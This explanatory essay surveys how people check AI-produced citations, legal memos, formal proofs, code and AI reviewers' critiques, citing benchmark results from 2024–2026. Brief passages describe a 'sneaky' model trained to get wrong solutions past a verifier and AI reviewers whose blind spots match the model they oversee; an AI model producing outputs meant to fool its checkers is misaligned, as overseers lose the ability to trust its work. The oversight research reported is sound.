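AI research assistants now run many searches for a single question and write long reports full of links. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research assistants on 130 questions. Software tested whether each link worked. An AI judge then decided whether the page was about the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. These are the results for five of the models:

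| Model | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who opened a few links to check that they led to sensible pages would have found almost nothing wrong with any of these models. The newer model did worse than the older one in both the Opus and GPT pairs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5.

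More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links kept working and the pages stayed relevant, so the decline would be hard to notice without reading the pages.

These scores probably understate how often the sources were adequate. Onweller and colleagues assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, and they counted uncertain cases as failures. An unsupported claim may also be true, but the reviewer still has to look for another source before relying on it.

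Citations fully support whole answers less often than single claims. According to the online summary *ai citation benchmarks*, Wu and colleagues found in their SourceCheckup study (2025) that only 55% of medical answers from GPT-4o with web search were fully supported by their citations.

Reviewers can leave the search for dead links to software. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten older systems. Between 3% and 13% of their links led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, so the pages probably never existed. The worst system, a Google research agent, gave 113 links per question, about 15 of them invented. At ten seconds each, a person would need 19 minutes just to open them all. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a link-checking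 tool, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%. A smaller model used the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures invented sources and unsupported claims separately. The test has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

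Fan and colleagues sampled up to five claims from each answer in law, research and medicine. An AI judge looked for the cited source, read the full text where it could, and counted the claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. In programming, the judge checked the whole answer for packages and functions that don't exist. The table gives the share of claims that were hallucinations or, for programming, the share of answers that contained at least one.

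| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and lowered it by less for GPT-5.2. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming.

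Search reduced invented sources by a larger proportion than unsupported claims. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a missing or incorrect source fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, missing or incorrect sources fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. With search, GPT-5.2 made about eight unsupported claims for every missing or incorrect source, compared with fewer than three without it. Reviewers have fewer errors to find, but finding most of those left requires reading the cited sources. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to PDF files, which the models could not open directly from search results.

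Fan and colleagues also had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, which took around ten hours. Each student therefore spent about five minutes per claim, or half that if ten hours was their combined time. The students agreed on 92.5% of the decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The AI judge matched their agreed verdict 88% of the time, so its figures are approximate.

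The questions are deliberately difficult and often concern obscure facts, so these rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The test supports the claim that stronger models make fewer errors. Without search, the average rate fell from 85% for GPT-5 nano to 72% for GPT-5 and 59% for GPT-5.2. In the fields that require citations, models made more errors later in a conversation, partly because they repeated bad references from earlier answers.

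### Citations in legal documents

The most relevant test for a lawyer is in *Who Checks the Citations?* by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026). They collected court filings that contained invented citations and worked out prompts that could have produced them. They gave 92 such prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations in CourtListener, a free database, and Westlaw, a commercial one. A citation counted as invented if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases.

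The GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for early GPT-4o models in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The rise is statistically significant, and OpenAI's tests found that GPT-5.1 Thinking made more false claims than its predecessor. Liu and colleagues did not test any later model, so the rise may have been temporary. Their count leaves out real cases that the models misdescribed.

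The newer models cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous. The median case chosen by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times in other documents, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o model. Less famous cases may fit the argument better, but lawyers are less likely to recognise them and free databases are less likely to include them. Models may also recall them less accurately. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes earlier research in which models reproduced references to scientific papers more accurately when those papers had more citations.

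Liu and colleagues show the number of citations per document only in a chart, but 8,000 citations across 736 documents is an average of about 11. To see how extra citations affect checking time, suppose an older model cites six cases in a memo and a newer one cites 15. The lawyer spends one minute per case confirming that it exists and ten minutes reading the relevant part of each real one. The example uses the error rates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1.

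| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases cited | 6 | 15 |
| Share invented | 25% | 6.57% |
| Invented cases per memo | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Time to confirm that cases exist | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time to read the real cases | 45 minutes | 140 minutes |
| Total checking time | 51 minutes | 155 minutes |

The newer memo contains fewer invented cases but takes three times as long to check, mostly because the lawyer has more real decisions to read. The number of citations would have to grow 3.8-fold before GPT-5.1 invented as many cases per memo as GPT-3.5.

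A lawyer who still had only 51 minutes could confirm that all 15 cases exist and then read three or four of them. This would catch the invented case but leave about ten real decisions unread, any of which the memo might misdescribe. The lawyer could also delete citations for points that another case already supports.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether AI systems could do the checking. They planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and added model-written summaries of court rulings, some of them wrong. The systems could search the web and CourtListener. The table shows the share of each kind of error that two of the systems found.

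| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| The page number is wrong | 53% | 4% |
| The quotation has altered words | 95% | 72% |
| The memo misstates what the court decided | 83% | 66% |

Both systems were best at the errors that a lawyer could find fastest. They did badly on page numbers, partly because free databases often omit them. A wrong page number forces the lawyer to search the whole judgment for the passage. CourtListener also has no information on whether a decision is still good law, so a system that relies on it can miss that a later court overruled a decision.

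GPT-5 found more errors overall, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one, compared with 76% for Opus 4.8. False alarms would probably make up a larger share in ordinary work, because Liu and colleagues put errors in half of the excerpts from briefs. Some false alarms came from real cases that were missing from CourtListener. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of these cases, and Google's weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds.

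When the person who files a document doesn't check it, opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges have to. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 filings with invented citations. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) describes a catalogue by the legal analyst Damien Charlotin, in which new cases rose from two or three a month to about five a day within roughly a year. Part of that increase must come from more people using AI to write filings.

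### Invented references in scientific papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three collections of preprints (papers posted before journal review) and from PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical papers. Even before ChatGPT, some references could not be matched to a real title because of misprints and gaps in databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the share of unmatched references from that period as a baseline and attributed the later increase to language models.

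By August 2025, invented references accounted for about 0.2% to 0.4% of all references in three of the four collections and 1.9% in SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that authors added 146,932 invented references to all four in 2025, assuming that the trend to August continued. They consider this estimate conservative because the method detects only titles that do not exist.

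Reviewers caught few of the invented references. Moderators at arXiv, a preprint site for physics, mathematics and computer science, let through an estimated 78.8% of them. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, though the papers they rejected contained invented references at 4.5 times the rate of the papers they accepted. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

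Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, which makes checking by hand slow. At the PubMed Central rate of 0.27%, a reviewer would look up about 370 references for each invented one, which takes about three hours at 30 seconds per reference. The authors who might have caught the mistake earlier were often inexperienced. On arXiv papers with invented references, the last authors had published 62% fewer earlier papers than their counterparts.

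An audit in *The Lancet* found far fewer invented references but a similar trend. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of biomedical papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The auditors found about 4,000 invented references among 97 million, or 0.004%. According to *Practical Neurology*, the auditors excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which invented papers often lack, and did not measure how many invented references they missed.

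### Why invented references can rise as models improve

The newest models rarely invent sources when they can search. In Onweller and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 produced one dead link in 2,159. But the number of invented references in published papers also depends on how many references models supply and how many mistakes authors catch. If models supply 10% of all references, invent 5% of those, and authors miss half, then 0.25% of published references are invented, close to the rate in PubMed Central. If better models invent only 2.5% but supply 30%, and authors still miss half, the share rises to about 0.38%.

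Many people also use models without search. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) tested four older models that had to cite from memory. The researchers could match at most 47.5% of a model's references to real works. When they asked only for papers from recent years, the share for Claude Sonnet fell from 38% to 12%, although the references still looked complete and nearly all had dates in the requested range.

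Some newer models invent more references per answer because they cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared Chinese models from 2025 with their 2026 successors, also without internet access. In all four pairs, the newer model gave more invented references per answer, even where the invented share of its references did not rise. This may be because developers trained the newer models to search and cite, and the models kept citing without a search tool. A user's prompt can make this worse. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, compared 36 documents from four AI systems and found more invalid references when the prompt demanded citations more strictly. Looser prompts more often led to unsupported claims with no invented reference.

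The share of invented references also varies by model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found a range from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found a range from 10.2% to 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate in that test, but it answered only about half the time. The 10.2% is a share of all its responses, including those where it didn't answer, so about a fifth of the references it gave were invented.

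People do not always know that a model has added a reference. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, told Bove that an AI tool had inserted an invented source while polishing one of his papers. The journal noticed and asked him about it.

Checking that a reference exists may also become less reliable. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of nonexistent papers because other papers have cited them. So far, this should rarely mislead someone who looks up a model's reference, because models in the biomedical test usually invented new references instead of repeating those already in circulation.

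### Whether readers open the sources

Most people searching the web do not follow the links in an AI answer. Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that, when a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits. Many of these searches were probably trivial, so the figure is weak evidence of how often professionals check sources. But Liu and colleagues list lawyers who told courts that they did not have time to check citations written by AI.

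Citations can also make people trust an answer they have not checked. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People reported more trust when an answer had citations, even random ones, and less trust when they checked the citations.

Sources can still protect people from errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a model. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. This result and Ding and colleagues' can both be right, because Ding and colleagues measured how much people said they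 trusted an answer, whereas Kim and colleagues measured whether people used it.

The benefit of citations can disappear if readers check much less because of them. Suppose searching for sources lowers the share of wrong claims from 15% to 10%, but a reader who used to check half the claims now checks one in five. Even if the reader catches every error in the claims they check, the number of wrong claims they miss rises from 7.5 to 8 per hundred claims.

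## Proofs, tests and AI reviewers

When a model cites a document, the reviewer still has to read it. The model can save the reviewer more time by submitting its work with a proof that a computer can verify, software tests or another model's critique. The reviewer then has to judge whether the check covers everything that matters.

### Formal proof

Lean is a programming language and proof checker for mathematics. An author writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a core program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from earlier ones. Nobody has to follow the proof, however long it is, but someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches what the author meant.

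Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who reads Lean would spot the mistake.

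That mistake would do little harm, because Lean would reject any attempt to prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of something weaker than the author claimed. The kernel can also have bugs, and Lean's developers had to fix one in 2026.

Formal proof saves the most reading when the theorem is short and its terms come from a library that experts have already checked. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the statement of the theorem takes only two lines. The post's author ran out of memory trying to run the whole proof through Lean, so Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

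Other theorems take far longer to read. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly outside the checked library. At ten lines a minute, a specialist would need more than nine hours to read them, and the post's author had not met anyone who had checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Lean accepted the proof. If the definitions had left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. However, Lean's acceptance would not reveal a definition so loose that it made the theorem easy to prove.

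A paper can also come with a valid formal proof of a different result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did this. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

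A reader who assumed that the code covered the main theorem would therefore have been wrong about 13% of the time. By comparison, three of the roughly 400 papers without code in OpenAI's release, or less than 1%, were retracted, all because of a sign error. That share may well rise as people read more of the papers. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

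Even a correct statement may need checking again later. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes joining two large collections of Lean code to prove a famous conjecture. As the collections grow, definitions can change, and a theorem's meaning can shift while the code still compiles. Guu warns of "semantic debt", which builds up when people reuse definitions that nobody has compared with the intended mathematics. Checking the meaning takes a lot of work, so it is tempting to rely on the fact that the code compiles instead.

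### What people still had to check in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that solutions to these equations can start smooth and reach infinite speed in a finite time. AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. OpenAI did not describe any human check of the formal statement.

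Outside experts then asked whether the theorem answered the question mathematicians cared about. The official prize problem has four versions, and OpenAI proved the two that allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". Lean could not settle that dispute. In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster largely removed the objection by using AI to prove blow-up with no outside force and verifying the result in Lean.

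People also had to check whether OpenAI's 166-page written proof matched its Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) argues that it did not. A mismatch would not make the theorem false, because Lean verified its own version of the argument, but the written proof could then contain a mistake that the Lean check would not catch. Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the written proof was correct but found it very hard to read (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans".

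Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and related objects, exists only in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as 17.4 million lines. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expected mathematicians to need some time to extract the proof's strategy. People can rely on the theorem before anyone understands why it is true, so checking a result can take much less work than learning from it.

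Experts read the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture sooner. The conjecture implies that quantum computers cannot be exponentially faster on yes-or-no questions about random data. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's AI system had a complete proof on the third day of its run and that Lean accepted it. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read the proof, sent comments and wrote a shorter explanation. InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) adds that Jim Halverson checked the proof and Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version. Halverson co-led the project, so his check was not independent.

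Aaronson (2026) believed the proof without yet understanding it, as described in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, because it had a Lean certificate and experts had understood it. The company told Aaronson about the proof several weeks before announcing it. Nobody has published how many hours people spent reading, but the explanation was ready within two days of the announcement.

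The best-documented human check is of OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were comparing the Lean definitions and problem statements with the standard ones, and the formal proof with the informal one. They announced the release of the Lean proof on 9 November, according to Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026). The release of the 1,147-page informal proof had to wait, as Lausson had reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026).

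Douglas and colleagues on the committee wrote in their statement of 25 November that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, a fault no proof checker tests for. The same day, after criticism of the delay, they released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed.

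In these cases, Lean removed nearly all the work of checking the logic. Specialists still had to do the rest, which took at least a week for Yang–Mills, but this was much less work than checking more than a thousand pages line by line.

Most work does not come with a precise statement to prove. A lawyer could use a verified program to calculate the notice date from the terms of a lease. The arithmetic would be correct, but the date would still be wrong if the terms came from the original lease and a later amendment had changed them.

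### Software tests

Software tests are the nearest equivalent in everyday work. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It takes seconds to run and almost no effort to repeat, but it covers only the behaviour somebody thought to test.

Code that passes its tests can still need human work before it is ready to merge. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to merge. It lacked documentation or tests of its own, or fell short of the project's standards. METR estimated that repairs would take 20 to 30 minutes per task, about a third of the time an experienced developer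 would need to do the whole task.

A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' inconsistency, which it estimated by also showing them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current models may do better. The tested models also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would.

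Suppose an agent writes 100 changes, 70 pass the tests, and 35 of those are fit to merge. The reviewer can send back the 30 that failed without reading them, but has to read all 70 that passed because the tests don't show which 35 are unfit. The tests therefore cut the number of changes to read by 30%. Assuming that no failing change was acceptable, they also raise the share of acceptable changes among those the reviewer reads from 35% to 50%.

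Some of those 35 would not count as missed errors if the reviewer let them through. Maintainers reject untidy code as well as code that does not work, and untidy code may slow later developers without ever harming a user. The half that METR measured is therefore an upper estimate of how often passing code does not work.

Reviewers can get more from tests if they write or read them themselves, since a test is often easier to understand than the code it covers. This works less well when one model writes both the code and the tests. If the customer wanted a discount applied after tax and the model writes both to apply it before, the code will pass the tests even though both are wrong.

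### Models that help a reviewer

When no proof or test is available, another model can read the work and point out possible faults. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an early success from 2022, in which people who saw model-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people working alone.

OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. OpenAI had people insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and on errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time. It also reported problems that did not exist, but people working with CriticGPT made fewer of these false reports than the model alone and caught a similar number of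 bugs. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are more than two years old, but it is still common for a model to propose faults and a person to decide which are real, as in the study.

Help of this kind can mislead people when the model is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Some read passages from a search, and others read ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false. Those who read explanations were about as accurate as those who read passages, and considerably faster. But when the explanation was wrong, they tended to believe it and did worse than people who had no help.

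Si and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, ChatGPT argued both for and against the claim. People then relied less on wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate overall than people with search results. In the other, people saw the explanation alongside the search results, and did no better than with the search results alone. Explanations may save time largely because people read them instead of the evidence.

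*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial at Google DeepMind that supports the same conclusion. People checked facts in model output with different kinds of AI help. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much, while showing only the search results and evidence it had found helped them judge better when to trust it. Accuracy also improved when the researchers used the AI's verdict where it was confident and a person's verdict elsewhere. This suggests that the lawyer would be better served by a tool that opens the relevant passage of each judgment without giving a verdict on the memo.

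Other researchers have had two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they were not allowed to read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so part of the benefit may have come from being able to check the evidence.

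Recchia and colleagues doubt that results on such tasks carry over to work that needs expert knowledge. They add that a judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. For example, a lawyer might send back a memo because of a misspelt name without noticing that the notice date is also wrong. The lawyer has technically detected a bad memo, but may approve it once the name is fixed.

FindTheFlaws tests whether a model can tell if a solution is flawed and identify the same error as an expert. It contains long solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, and experts marked the errors in most of them. One programming task uses only arguments in which the verdict on a piece of code is right but the description of its flaw is wrong. The law set has experts' verdicts on 522 sentences about American contract and evidence law.

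In the 2025 version, experts outperformed the best model on some tasks. For the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues tested models up to OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and performance still varied by task. Current models are much stronger, so these results do not show what a good AI reviewer would miss today. GPT-5's uneven record on legal briefs suggests that performance still depends heavily on the type of error.

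### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. Suppose each model, working alone, gets 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the reviewer will correctly answer 90% of the questions the first model got wrong, so it can flag those errors. If the reviewer makes the same mistake on half of those questions, it can catch at most 50% of the errors, even though each model still gets only 10% of questions wrong.

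Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a way to measure this overlap. Simple agreement is misleading, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. Their measure, called CAPA, compares the observed agreement with what two otherwise unrelated models of the same accuracy would show:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

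For multiple-choice questions with k options, the expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies. The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option. In the full version, Goel and colleagues use the probabilities that the models give to each option, so two models count as more alike if they also give higher probabilities to the same alternatives.

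Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, κ is about 0.28. If they always agree, κ is 1, and one can never correct the other by comparing answers.

Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for the judged models' accuracy, and that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. Using a reviewer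 model from a different developer may therefore help less than expected.

Part of the apparent rise in shared mistakes among stronger models could come from faults in the tests. Some answer keys are wrong, so strong models that answer those questions correctly appear to share a mistake. As models improve, these questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Multiple-choice tests also measure only whether two models give the same answer from memory. A reviewer that searches the web, runs the code or reads the original lease can find an error that it would have made itself. The AI reviewer therefore needs evidence that the author model did not have. For example, rereading a memo about a lease will not reveal an amendment that the author model never saw.

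Fewer errors can also get through even when the overlap is higher. Suppose an older model makes 20 errors in a hundred memos and its AI reviewer shares 30% of them, while a newer model makes five and its reviewer shares 80%. If the reviewers catch all the other errors, six reach the lawyer with the older pair and four with the newer. That gain can disappear if the lawyer trusts the newer pair enough to stop reading the memos.

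### Training models to write checkable work

Developers can also train a model to make its own work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. They first trained a strong model only to get the right answers. Its solutions became more accurate but harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them.

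Kirchner and colleagues trained three models against one another. A small "verifier" learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" model earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and a "sneaky" model earned reward for wrong solutions that it rated as correct. The verifier then trained on the sneaky model's best attempts, and the cycle repeated. Over successive rounds, people who had taken no part in the training became more accurate at judging the helpful model's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky model's.

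The helpful model's solutions were more legible, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone. Recchia and colleagues call the loss modest. A developer could avoid it by letting one model find the answer and training another to explain it. The work on the Aaronson–Ambainis proof was divided in a similar way, except that four people wrote the explanation.

The same trade-off may help explain why some of the 2026 proofs are so hard to read. A system that succeeds whenever Lean accepts its proof does no better by making the argument clear to people. In mathematics that is tolerable, because Lean can check the logic while people work on the explanation. Legal memos have no equivalent check. Kirchner and colleagues' method is also hard to apply to them, because it needs problems with known answers to train the verifier to recognize correct solutions. A law firm would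 have to supply thousands of memos that experts had already checked.

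## Whether models make the same kinds of mistakes as people

When no proof or test can settle whether a legal memo is right, the lawyer reviewing it relies on experience of how memos go wrong, gained mostly from people's work. Junior associates misread long clauses, confuse similar cases and get careless late at night. If a model makes the same kinds of mistakes, the lawyer already knows where to look for them.

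A model's mistakes can resemble people's in three ways. A model and an associate might fail on the same memos. They might make the same error, such as writing the same wrong date. Or the model might make its mistakes on work that people find hard, such as interpreting a lease with five amendments, rather than on easy work, such as copying the client's name. Each kind of resemblance needs its own measure because a model can show one without the others.

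### Measures of resemblance

Error consistency measures whether two workers fail on the same tasks. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed it for comparing people with image-recognition models. Like CAPA, the measure of similarity between models, it corrects for the agreement expected by chance, but it ignores which wrong answer each worker gave. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies:

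expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The score, κ, uses the same formula as CAPA, so it is 0 if the two agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

Suppose a model and an associate each work out the notice date for the same 100 leases, and each gets 20 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they would be expected to both be right on 64 leases and both be wrong on 4, for an expected agreement of 68%.

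| Leases both get wrong | Leases both get right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 1 |

Among ten people who identified images for *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), κ averaged 0.49 across all pairs, well below 1, and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. In two of three experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, κ between image models and human observers was close to zero, although the models were very consistent with one another.

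*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested work closer to a lawyer's, giving people and AI agents the same search tool and 500 questions about 800 PDF documents. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the people each answered about 82% correctly, but their κ was only 0.24, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy. People alone solved 54 questions and the model alone solved 53. When only the people failed, they had usually found the right page but misread it, whereas the model's solo failures were as likely to come from searching the wrong document as from misreading the right one.

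These figures imply that people could answer about three in five of the questions the model got wrong. A reviewer who repeats the search could therefore correct many of the model's errors. If the model failed on the same questions as people, its errors would be easier for a reviewer to predict but harder to correct.

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested whether models give the same wrong answers as students. They used 3,202 multiple-choice questions with records of students' answers. Each question had three wrong options, so a model that picked among them at random would choose the one most common among students a third of the time. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, chose it in 51.6% of its errors, and the largest of the same family, with 72 billion, in 59.3%. When the models instead scored the text of each option separately, the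 shares fell to 39.0% and 42.6%.

The larger model also made far fewer errors, 435 compared with 1,781. As a result, it gave the wrong answer students chose most often about 258 times, compared with about 919 for the small model. Its errors were slightly more humanlike, but a reviewer would have seen fewer humanlike errors from it.

Liu and colleagues also calculated an alignment score, which gives partial credit for less popular mistakes. The score is the share of students who chose the model's wrong answer divided by the share who chose the most popular wrong answer. If 30%, 20% and 15% of students chose the three wrong options and the model chose the second, the score is 20/30, or 0.67. A model that chose at random among the three would score 0.72 on average. The models' averages of 0.73 to 0.80 are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what random choice would have scored on the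 same questions.

The remaining measure sorts tasks by how hard people find them and compares the model's error rate across difficulty levels. A model that makes the same kinds of mistakes as people should make almost no errors on the tasks people find easiest.

### Human fallacies in stronger models

People draw some wrong conclusions so often that psychologists can predict them. For example, suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. People often conclude that Mary has an ace, but this doesn't follow.

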